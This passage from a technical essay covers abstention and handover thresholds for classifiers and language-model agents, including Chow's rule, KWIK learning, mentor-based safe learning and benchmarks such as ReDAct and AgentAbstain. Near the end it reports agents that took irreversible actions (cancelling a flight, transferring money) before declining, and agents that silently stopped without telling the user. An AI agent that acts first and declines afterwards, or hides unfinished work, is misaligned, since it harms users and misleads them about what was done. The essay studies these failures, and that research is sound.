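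The paper's own method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), trains for ranking instead. It pools several answers to each of several questions and sorts them by stated confidence. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. Each answer's weight is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong, so the penalty for the most confident error is about eight times that for the least confident one. The total reward for the pool is highest when the answers are in order of their true chance of being right.

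With an ordinary correctness reward, a model learns nothing from a question it gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, because all the attempts earn the same reward. Under RLSR, the attempts can still earn different rewards because the model's confidence differs between them.

The researchers report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than with the correctness reward or RLCR, both on tasks like those in training and on others. They judge this largely by AURC, the area their reward is built from. The method doesn't aim for calibrated confidence. A single answer with a 60% chance of being right earns more reward on average the higher it ranks, so the model has an incentive to overstate its confidence in that answer. A developer with a confidence target t would have to find the matching cut-off on labelled data, whereas the confidence of a perfectly trained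 RLCR model could be compared with t directly.

### Unknown answers and questions without answers

A model may fail to answer because it lacks a fact that others know. Kalai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model trained only to imitate text should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such facts, and a web search may supply them.

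Other questions have no answer to find. They may rest on a false premise, ask for something nobody knows, or leave out a detail needed to tell what the user means. More knowledge can help a model recognise such a question but can't supply an answer.

The two kinds of question need different scoring. "I don't know Kalai's birthday" is a rejection and scores 0. "This treaty was never signed" is a claim, like the label "not a digit", so it should score 1 if it is right and get the full penalty if it is wrong. If a test treats both replies as correct abstentions, a model can get full marks on the test's unanswerable questions by answering "I don't know" to everything.

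AA-Omniscience avoids the second kind. Its question writers filtered out or revised ambiguous questions so that each has one correct answer, and the grader counts a request for more context as an abstention. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two names, one of them right, also counts as not attempted. The results are therefore little help in judging how models handle false premises or ambiguity.

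*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually improves accuracy. A carefully written prompt helped but did not solve the problem. The results are for models from the first half of 2025 and may not apply to current ones.

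The available evidence may also be insufficient to answer a scientific question. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used language models to break claims into separate conditions. A second model then estimated whether sentences from the scientific literature supported or contradicted each condition. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the system could label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. It could also abstain when its confidence was low, which is different from labeling the evidence insufficient.

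The researchers tested six language models on SciFact and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between models, but rejecting low-confidence cases substantially reduced the error rate at moderate coverage.

Their confidence score, however, reflects only the strength of the evidence on whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence, for or against. If a claim has two essential conditions, one with a score of 0.95 in its favour and one with almost no evidence either way, the system labels the claim as lacking enough information and assigns that label a confidence of 0.95. That number comes from the first condition and gives no reason to trust the label. Their stated costs also set the cost of abstaining to zero, so no policy can do better than abstaining on everything. To choose a threshold, a laboratory would first have to decide the cost of an unanswered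 question.

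## Why a one-decision threshold changes for an agent that acts in steps

An agent here is a program that works on a task through a series of actions, such as a language model that edits files, runs commands and sends emails. Before each action, it can go ahead or ask a helper, which may be a person or a stronger model. Asking defers a single step, and the agent carries on with the task once it has the answer.

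The proofs behind Chow's rule assume that each case involves a single decision, all errors are equally bad, rejection has a fixed penalty, cases don't affect one another, and the posteriors are known. All five assumptions can fail when an agent carries out a task in steps.

### Comparing two futures

An agent's action changes what it will face later, so its cost includes more than the loss at the current step. Let c be the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

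c + (expected future cost after asking) < (expected future cost after acting).

The expected loss from acting includes the harm from a possible error now and the losses from all later errors and questions. An engineer who knows the probabilities and the loss from each outcome can calculate the expected losses of acting and asking by working backwards from the last step. Nothing follows that step, so only the immediate losses need to be compared. The smaller expected loss is then used as the future loss for the step before it, and so on back to the start.

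When one step is left and the helper is always right, the future cost is zero after asking and r(x) times the cost of an error after acting. The agent should ask when r(x) exceeds c divided by the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule, with that ratio as the reject cost d.

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files and is about to delete a folder that is 90% likely to be a duplicate. It can instead ask a helper who is always right, at a penalty of 0.2. The best decision depends on what a wrong deletion leads to.

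| After a wrong deletion | Expected cost of deleting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody rebuilds the folder at a cost of 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.20 | Delete |
| The company also loses later work worth 5 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.60 | 0.20 | Ask |
| The same, but in 80% of cases somebody notices in time and undoes the deletion for 0.1 | 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 6) = 0.128 | 0.20 | Delete |

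The agent's confidence is 0.9 in every row, so no single threshold on confidence gives the right answer in all three. Chow's formula still works if the designer recalculates the cost of an error for each situation. That cost is 1, 6 and 1.28 in the three rows, so the thresholds are 0.80, 0.97 and 0.84.

The estimate of future losses now matters as much as the estimate of confidence. In the last row, deleting is better only if somebody notices at least 68% of wrong deletions in time. If backups exist but nobody looks at the folder for a year, the second row describes the situation better.

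The agent may also be able to compare the contents of the two folders before deleting anything. Say this read-only check costs 0.02 and always reveals a mistake. The agent then needs to ask only in the 10% of cases where the check fails, for a total expected cost of

0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Checking first has a lower expected loss than deleting or asking straight away in all three rows. When a wrong deletion has a loss of 6, even a check that misses one mistake in ten has an expected loss of 0.098, about half that of asking. Chow's machine can't check first because it has already received its signal when it decides.

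### Early errors, late errors and reusable answers

The same mistake can do more harm at the beginning of a task than at the end. If a wrong deletion causes a loss of 1 and also ruins work worth 0.1 for each remaining step, the total loss is 6 with 50 steps left, 2 with ten left and 1 at the last step. With c at 0.2, the confidence threshold falls from 0.97 to 0.90 and then to 0.80. But an early error also leaves more time for somebody to notice it, which reduces the expected loss if the damage is reversible.

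Asking can have lasting effects too. Suppose an agent must decide whether to delete each of five folders, and its only doubt about all of them is whether the company still uses an old naming scheme. It is 90% confident about the scheme. Each wrong deletion carries a loss of 1, and asking a question carries a loss of 0.2. If the agent considers only the first folder, it should delete, because the expected loss of 0.1 is less than 0.2. But deleting all five has an expected loss of 0.5, while a single question would resolve the doubt about every folder for a loss of 0.2. In the general comparison, the answer lowers the future loss after asking.

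Asking about a trivial step may also make it harder to get a prompt, careful answer about an important one later in the task. A person who has already answered 40 questions may be slower to answer the next one, or may approve the request without reading it.

### How small error rates add up

Chow's rule minimises the sum of separate losses. For many tasks the result is only useful if every step is right, in which case the chances of success multiply. If an agent makes 50 independent decisions and accepts a 2% chance of error on each, the share of flawless runs is

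0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

For 95% of runs to be flawless, the error rate has to be about 0.1% per step, since 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.95.

We can apply this to the running example by treating its five groups as five kinds of step, with 10 of each in a 50-step task. The agent acts on the easier kinds and asks a perfect helper about the rest.

| Groups on which the agent acts | Questions per run | Error rate per step | Flawless runs |
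|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 4.2% | 12% |
| A, B | 30 | 1.2% | 55% |
| A | 40 | 0.2% | 90% |
| Half of A | 45 | 0.1% | 95% |

The first row is Chow's rule at d = 0.2. This policy is right when each error is five times as bad as asking a question, but it works poorly if one error spoils the whole task. To have a 95% chance of finishing the task without an error, the agent has to ask about nine steps in ten, including half of those on which it is 99% likely to be right.

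When one error ruins the whole run, the value of asking about a step also depends on how the agent handles the other steps. Suppose a ruined run counts as a loss of 1, each of the 50 steps has a 2% chance of error if the agent acts without asking, and nobody can tell whether a run has failed until it ends. If the other 49 steps are safe, asking about one step reduces the expected loss by 0.02. If the agent acts on all the others without asking, asking about one reduces it by only 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 0.007, because the run will probably fail anyway.

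If each question costs 0.015, applying Chow's rule separately at each step means asking every time, because the 0.02 risk of error is higher than the cost of asking. That costs 0.75 per run, while never asking costs 0.64. Asking at every step becomes the cheapest policy only if a question costs less than about 0.013. Asking at only some of these identical steps is never the cheapest, because preventing errors at those steps helps little if the run is likely to fail at another.

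### Errors that are related or repairable

The 36% figure can hold even when the steps are not independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the risk at each step as the chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through the whole task is then the product of the chances of getting through each step. An agent with a 2% risk at every step therefore still has a 36% chance of a flawless run.

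The result is different if 2% is the average error rate over all runs and steps. Errors often come in clusters, for example because the agent misunderstood the instructions at the start. Suppose half of all runs have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 4% per step. The average is still 2%, but 56% of runs are error-free. In the extreme case, 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 98% are error-free.

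Adding up the error rates of the steps gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one error in a run, even if the designer doesn't know how the errors are related. For 50 steps, that limit is 50 times the average error rate. At an average rate of 0.1%, at least 95% of runs will therefore be free of errors. At 2%, the limit is 100%, so it no longer tells the designer anything useful.

Many errors are also repairable. If the agent or someone else catches and fixes 80% of them, a 2% error rate per step falls to 0.4%, and 82% of 50-step runs end with no unfixed errors. If every error takes the same amount of work to fix and doesn't affect later steps, the total work is proportional to the number of errors, which averages one per 50-step run at the 2% rate. Chow's rule is then the right policy for each step.

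### The value of waiting

Chow's machine sees one signal and then labels the character or rejects it. Twelve years before Chow's first paper, Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) described a different alternative to deciding, taking another observation. Wald developed the method to test batches of manufactured goods.

The test compares two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the observations so far under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. If the ratio is above an upper limit, the tester accepts the first hypothesis. If it is below a lower limit, the tester accepts the second. Otherwise, the tester makes another observation.

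Suppose a digit is equally likely to be a four or a nine, and each new scan points to the right one 70% of the time, independently of the others. A scan that points to four multiplies the odds of a four by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a scan that points to nine divides them by 7/3. If the machine stops as soon as one digit is three scans ahead, the odds in favor of that digit are (7/3)³ = 12.7 to 1, so 7.3% of its answers are wrong. It needs 6.4 scans on average. A machine that always takes the same number of scans and goes with the majority needs 13 to be at least as accurate, since 11 scans give an error rate of 7.8%.

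The sequential probability ratio test reduces the average number of scans by stopping early on easy digits and taking more scans of hard ones. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equally low error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

The option to look again changes when a machine should reject. Take a digit that is a four with probability 0.70 and a nine with probability 0.30, with a cost of 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. Chow's rule rejects it. But suppose the machine can scan it again for 0.02, and the new scan is right 90% of the time. There are two possible results:

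- With probability 0.66 the scan points to a four. The chance of error drops to 4.5%, and the machine labels the digit.
- With probability 0.34 it points to a nine. Neither digit is now at least 80% likely, so the machine rejects the case.

The expected cost is 0.02 + 0.66 × 0.045 + 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.118, well below the 0.2 for rejecting at once.

### Handing over in the middle of an answer

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies this idea to a small language model that can pass a question to a larger one partway through writing its answer. The small model writes in T steps, and each step produces a signal, such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A separate estimator uses the signals so far to calculate b, the probability that the finished answer would be right. The penalties are κ for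 each step, γ for handing over, and L for a wrong final answer. The larger model is right with probability q.

At the last step, giving the answer has an expected cost of (1 − b)L, and handing over has one of γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is therefore better when

b < q − γ/L.

If the helper is perfect, q is 1 and the threshold is 1 − γ/L, which is Chow's rule with d = γ/L. An imperfect helper adds its error rate to d, as with the clerk in the first section.

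Before the last step, the small model can also write one more step and decide later. The next signal leaves b unchanged on average, so waiting doesn't itself make success more likely. Waiting is still useful because the signal may move b far enough in either direction to change the decision.

Shaikh calculated the best thresholds for a simulation with 40 steps, L = 1, γ = 0.15, κ = 0.002 and q = 0.9. The threshold is 0.75 at the last step and between 0.02 and 0.08 at the earlier steps. If b is 0.3 halfway through, the small model should therefore keep writing, but if b is 0.3 at the end, it should hand over. The earlier thresholds are lower because one more step adds only 0.002 to the loss, and the simulated signals separate most right answers from wrong ones within a few steps.

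A simpler rule compares handing over now with finishing the answer and never handing over. It ignores the chance to decide later, so its threshold at the first step is about 0.83, well above the 60% of questions that the small model gets right. The simulation gave these results for 40,000 questions, where the total cost includes computation, handovers and wrong answers:

| Rule | Right answers | Total cost per question |
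|---|---|---|
| Compare only with finishing | 93.4% | 0.195 |
| One constant threshold, chosen by trial | 95.8% | 0.153 |
| Best threshold for each step | 96.0% | 0.151 |

The simple rule handed over 68% of questions, most of them at the first step, while the best schedule handed over 40%. Most of the improvement came from waiting for more evidence. A threshold that varied from step to step did almost no better than a well-chosen constant one.

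Thresholds can also be high in the early steps. When Shaikh raised the cost of a step tenfold, to 0.02, writing all 40 steps cost 0.8, far more than handing over. During the first 20 steps, the best policy was to hand over at once for nearly any value of b. The threshold fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose again towards the end.

Waiting is also harmless in this model because it only means writing more text. An agent that can learn more only by deleting more folders can't wait without risking harm. The argument for low early thresholds applies to agents when their next steps are reversible or read-only.

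Shaikh's main conclusion is that calibration matters more than the decision rule. Some of the evidence supports this. When 30% of the failing answers produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over fewer questions. But the table shows a large difference between decision rules that use the same correct probabilities. The mathematical argument for the conclusion also applies only to a single choice between handing over and finishing, not to the full problem with later decisions. The relative importance of calibration and the decision rule will depend on the application.

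### A small test on code models

Shaikh also tested handing over with two real Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. Each task had automatic checks of whether the code works. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. A statistical model estimated b from running averages of three signals.

The policy used one constant threshold, so the test doesn't measure the value of a schedule. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. For comparison, Shaikh let the small model finish every answer before handing over the least confident ones. At about the same accuracy, this produced 1.41 times as many tokens as the small model alone, while handing over midway produced 0.98 times as many.

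That comparison counts a token from the large model the same as one from the small model, although the large model needs several times as much computation per token. The figure of 0.98 therefore understates the computation that handing over requires. The saving from abandoning bad answers early is real, but its size in money or energy is unclear. The test also used only one pair of models and one run.

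At the start, the estimator could hardly tell good answers from bad ones. Its ranking quality was 0.51, where a random ranking gives 0.5, and rose to 0.76 by the end, so a policy that hands over early has to rely on weak evidence. The large model was also much less reliable on the tasks that the small one failed. It solved 54 of those 97, or 56%, compared with 81% overall. A threshold based on its overall accuracy would therefore overestimate the benefit of handing over difficult tasks.

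### When actions change later inputs

An agent's actions change the files, web page or conversation it sees next, whereas a digit reader has no influence on which cheque comes next. Engineers usually set a threshold using records of past tasks, perhaps ones that people carried out. Once the agent acts for itself, it may reach situations that are rare or absent in those records. This shift results from the agent's own policy, so it can occur without the changes in the outside world that cause ordinary distribution shift.

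Suppose a threshold gives an error rate of 2% per step on past records, where every earlier step was right. After one unnoticed error, the agent is working with a wrong file or a false belief, and its error rate rises to 10%. Those records would lead us to expect one error in a 50-step run, but the agent makes about 2.5 on average. The share of flawless runs is still 36%, since it depends only on the error rate before the first error, but failed runs contain many more errors than expected.

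The agent's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. If it mistakes the wrong file for the right one, each later step can look routine. Setting a new threshold using the agent's own runs helps, but the new threshold changes the agent's actions and therefore its later inputs, so engineers may have to repeat the process several times.

If engineers learn the right action only when the agent is unsure and asks, they get no data on the steps where it was confident, so they can't tell whether those steps are as reliable as they seem. The agent can fill this gap by also asking about a few randomly chosen steps that it would otherwise have taken on its own.

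### Learners that know what they know

Some theoretical guarantees hold even when a learner's behaviour affects its later inputs. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework known by the initials of its title, KWIK. An input arrives at each step, and the learner gives an answer or says "I don't know". The framework has two requirements:

- Every answer must be accurate to within a chosen tolerance. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit.
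- The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must have an upper limit. Each time it does so, it sees the right answer, possibly with some noise.

The guarantee must hold for any sequence of inputs, including the worst possible one, so it covers sequences that the learner's own actions produce. In exchange, the learner must know a set of possible rules that contains the true one.

If the set of possible rules is finite and there is no noise, the learner can work like El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free classifier, answering only when all the rules that fit what it has seen agree. Unlike that classifier, it is told the right answer whenever it abstains. That answer eliminates at least one rule, so with N rules, the learner abstains at most N − 1 times.

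Li and colleagues describe a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict from who is present whether there will be a fight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The owner therefore has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times, even if every evening brings a different group.

For other sets of rules, the limit is far too high to be useful. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 codes opens a lock, and the learner has to predict whether a given code will work. It can't rule out a code until that code has been tried, so to avoid any mistakes, it may have to abstain 1,023 times. A learner that is allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. It predicts "no" until it is wrong once, which identifies the code.

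Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out in general how much permitting a mistake reduces the number of abstentions. Their learner abstains only if a large enough minority of the remaining rules disagrees with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. If it follows the majority and is wrong, only the small minority of rules remains, and the learner can finish without further mistakes. With N rules and one permitted mistake, the maximum number of abstentions falls from N − 1 to about √(2N), or from 4,999 to about 100 for 5,000 rules.

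The learner gets that saving only if it can survive the mistake. The same limit applies to one use of the KWIK framework, in which an agent tries an unfamiliar road to find out how long it takes. This is sensible when the worst outcome is a slightly longer trip, but not when the road may end at a cliff.

### Asking before errors that cannot be undone

Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that an agent can recover from any mistake or start again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it can't. The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can't tell which is which without further information, and it can't undo its choice. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it the right action.

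Because a mentor alone isn't enough, Plaut and colleagues (2024) also assume that the agent can transfer advice between similar situations. If it uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. Even then, they prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

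The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 100,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 10,000 times. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has an average 1 in 400,000 risk of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one third. That chance can fall to zero as the task gets longer, if the number of sections grows and the agent asks about an ever smaller share of its steps.

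The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known set that is simple enough for an agent to learn the policy if mistakes were harmless. For the more complex of these sets, the inputs also mustn't be concentrated on a few points that an adversary could choose. The algorithm follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. A situation is familiar if it is close to an earlier one in which the mentor took the action that the policy now proposes. As the task gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

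The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions affect later situations. It compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. Some earlier guarantees judged an agent only by how well it did in the situations it had reached. An agent that had already made an irreversible mistake could count as perfect, because no action could improve its position. The 2025 paper's comparison penalises such an agent for every reward it can no longer obtain.

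This comparison makes the requirement on errors much stricter. One wrong action can lose the reward for all the remaining steps, so a low average rate of dangerous errors is not enough. The total risk over the task has to shrink as the task gets longer, so the algorithm defines "familiar" more narrowly for longer tasks. It also asks about some randomly chosen steps, so it learns about steps where it would not otherwise have asked, and it uses the answers to improve its policy.

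The algorithm's threshold is a distance between situations, whereas Chow's is a probability of error. The algorithm is closer to what Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection than to ambiguity rejection. It needs exact distances, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, still an unsolved problem. They also assume that the agent can observe its situation completely, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

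Progress can also be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constant factors, with n = 1 this is about 3% after a million steps. With n = 10 it is still 53%, and it takes 10²² steps to reach 10%. The researchers suggest that starting with recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

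Neither paper assigns a penalty to asking a question. The researchers treat the number of questions and the loss relative to the mentor as separate objectives because they see no clear way to choose the trade-off between them. Their results show that an agent can learn to ask rarely without taking much more risk than its mentor, but a designer who knows the penalty for asking can't use them to derive the best threshold.

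## Experiments with agents that abstain or hand over

Researchers have tested two ways of limiting what an agent does alone. In some experiments, a rule outside the agent passes a step or a finished result to a person or a stronger model when a confidence score is too low. In others, the agent itself has to notice that it should stop.

### Robots that ask when several actions remain possible

*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system that uses a rule outside the language model to decide when the robot should ask for help. The model assigns a probability to each action the robot could take next, and the robot keeps every action whose probability is above a cut-off. If exactly one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

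The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a relative of the conformal risk control described earlier. The guarantee has to cover a whole task, so engineers calibrate on tasks instead of steps. For each recorded task, they note the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. With 99 recorded tasks and a 10% limit on failures, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If a new task comes from the same source, its lowest probability is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has at most a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off. If it doesn't fall below, the robot keeps the right action at every step.

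Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 and the robot has to fetch a mug. If two mugs have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, it asks which one to bring. If they have 0.85 and 0.10, it brings the first.

This guarantee holds even though the robot's actions change what it sees next. As long as the robot keeps the right action among its options at each step, it either takes that action or learns it from the person, so it stays on the path that the recorded tasks follow. The guarantee requires new tasks to resemble the recorded ones, the right action to be among the initial candidates, and the person to answer correctly. The 10% limit is an error target for whole tasks and doesn't account for how much a question burdens the person.

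Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) object in *ReDAct* that scoring every possible action takes a lot of computation when there are many, and that the robot depends on a person being available.

### Handing single actions to a larger model

In ReDAct, an agent has a small, cheap language model and a large, expensive one. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then names an action. If the small model's uncertainty about the action is above a threshold, the large model generates its own reasoning and chooses the action instead.

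Piatrashyn and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens in the action. One score is the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is a token's probability. Another, which they call perplexity, is the average of −log p. A third is the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

To find out which score best detects bad steps, the researchers ran the small model Qwen3-80B on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent might have to heat an egg or put away a cup. ALFWorld doesn't specify the right action at each step, so they had GPT-5.2 judge all 2,411 steps, and it marked 1,555 as correct and 856 as incorrect. Reasonable exploration counted as correct, while going in circles or searching the same place again counted as incorrect, so an "incorrect" step was often wasteful rather than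 harmful.

The table shows how well each score ranks correct steps above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Uncertainty score | From the action | From the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sum of −log p | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Average of −log p (perplexity) | 0.684 | 0.616 |

Scores from the action did better, and no method that compares several sampled actions beat them. But the sum over the reasoning text was almost as good as perplexity over the action, so the reasoning was more informative than the researchers suggest. Even the best score ranks an incorrect step ahead of a correct one 29% of the time.

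The researchers chose the threshold that would have produced an average of five handovers per task on the same 100 tasks. They then tested the agent on 400 ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 steps each. For comparison, they handed over steps at random. The first four rows show the share of tasks completed.

| | Large model is GPT-5.2 | Large model is Qwen3-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 68.3% |
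| Random handover | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Handover by perplexity | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| Handovers, random | 1,487 | 1,141 |
| Handovers, perplexity | 1,447 | 1,140 |

When handover was based on perplexity, the pair did about as well as either large model alone. GPT-5.2 chose 1,447 actions, about 15% as many as when it did all the tasks itself. But random handover produced about 70% of the same improvement over the small model, possibly because a different model can break a loop whenever it takes over. The further gains from perplexity were 3 to 4 percentage points, and the success rates had standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, so neither gain is clear on its own.

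Perplexity-based handover also did better than random handover in MiniGrid, where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. When Qwen3-80B handed over to GPT-5.2 based on perplexity, the agents completed 95.0% of 200 tasks with 697 handovers, compared with 93.0% and 892 handovers under the random rule. GPT-5.2 alone completed 99.0%. In ALFWorld, the comparison with Llama3.3-70B as the small model isn't fair, because the perplexity rule used about 30% more handovers than the random rule.

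Piatrashyn and colleagues acknowledge that handovers shift the calibration of their threshold. They set it while the small model was working alone, but each action by the large model changes the later situations and therefore the later uncertainty scores. They call the effect slight, but on ALFWorld perplexity led to 3.6 handovers per task with GPT-5.2 and 2.9 with Qwen3-480B, compared with the planned five. Random handover with GPT-5.2 also fell short, at 3.7. Its rate per step was fixed, so its shortfall must come from shorter runs rather than changed scores. The researchers suggest readjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with handovers switched on.

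On ALFWorld, most handovers also came late in a task. The researchers explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as a failing attempt goes on. The score may therefore detect the consequences of an early mistake better than the mistake itself. Late detection is acceptable when the agent can still correct the mistake, for example by walking back to the right cupboard, but not when the mistake can't be undone, as when it has deleted a folder.

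### Whether help would improve the result

KnowNo and ReDAct use only the agent's uncertainty to decide when to hand over. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the value of support, the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. They limit the missed-support error, which is the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acts alone, out of all cases where help would have improved it. They prove that the agent can stay within this limit with the fewest requests by asking for help when the value of support is above a threshold.

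An agent learns whether help is useful only when it receives help. The algorithm therefore always asks for help above the threshold and sometimes asks at random below it. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, the algorithm asked far less often than the model did when deciding on its own, and its missed-support error was similar or lower.

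For tasks with a checkable answer, the researchers count support as valuable only if the agent was wrong and the supported answer is right. This ignores the harm from bad advice. Consider the smeared character from the first section, which the machine and the clerk each misread 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the clerk corrects a wrong label with probability 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, but also spoils a right one with probability 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. By this definition the clerk's help has a value of 0.21, but its net benefit is zero. The definition works well when the helper is nearly always right. For other helpers, the designer should subtract the chance that help makes the answer worse.

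### Testing both halves of a pair

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair use the same simulated environment and differ in one detail, such as a missing name, a broken tool or a conflicting record. The agent should complete one task, and should decline the other or ask for clarification about it. If the test contained only tasks that should be declined, an agent that declined everything would get full marks.

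The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, because each pair has one task it should complete and one it should decline. An agent that ignores the details and acts on each task with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 environments. In about half the pairs, the task requires a change such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in the rest it requires only a report. For tasks that require a change, software checks whether the agent made it, and a language model, GPT-5.4, judges whether the final reply declines the task. The two checks must agree. For reports, only GPT-5.4's judgment counts. Automated systems wrote the tasks. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

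The 17 language models tested range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, they completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined. The average score for pairs was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, statistically tied with Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

Newer models may do better, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect that higher ability alone will be enough. Recent Claude and Gemini models improved on pairs mainly by declining more of the right tasks, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but declined fewer of those they should have. Most models were slightly less likely to decline one task in a pair if they completed the other.

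Accuracy also depended on the reason for stopping. On average, models got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when sources conflicted. In 74% of failures where the problem only became visible during the task, the agent had already received the relevant information but continued anyway.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

Unlike a classifier, which does nothing else with a case it rejects, an agent can say that it is declining a task after it has already carried out the critical action. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. It occurred in 2.6% of runs on tasks that agents should have declined. On those tasks where the action would change something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

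In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, which left the traveller with no flight. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing but still transferred $500. Three models tried to send $5 million from an account, and the transfer failed only because the balance was too low.

When an agent abstains after it has already made an error, stopping adds a delay to the loss from the error. The user may also wrongly believe that nothing has happened. A test that checked only the agent's final reply would count the abstention as a success.

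The opposite mismatch was more common. In 17.8% of runs, the agent held back without saying that anything was wrong. This avoids the harmful action, but it is less visible than an ordinary reject, so the user may not know that the task is unfinished or what information would allow it to continue.

### What the tests reveal about cost

If a wrong report is usually easier to correct than a wrong deletion, Chow's rule implies that agents should be more willing to stop before a deletion than before a report. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. Agents correctly declined 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for a report. The judge classified about the same share of replies as refusals in both groups.

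This is evidence against a simple form of caution, but it doesn't measure how agents respond to the cost of an error. The benchmark doesn't assign costs to errors, so the right answer to each task is the same whether an error would cost $1 or $1 million. The two groups also contain different tasks, and a wrong medical report can do more harm than a wrongly moved file. A direct test would repeat the same uncertain task with different stated losses, as Kalai and colleagues propose for questions, and check whether the agent's threshold changes.

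Which agent is best can also depend on how bad each kind of failure is. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had nearly identical scores for pairs, but Gemini failed 9.5% of the tasks it should have completed and 34.6% of those it should have declined, while Opus failed 23.5% and 21.0%. If both kinds of task are equally common, Opus has the lower expected loss when a failure to decline is more than 1.03 times as bad as a failure to complete. If agents should decline only one task in 20, that threshold rises to about 20 times.

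### Stopping because a condition is missing

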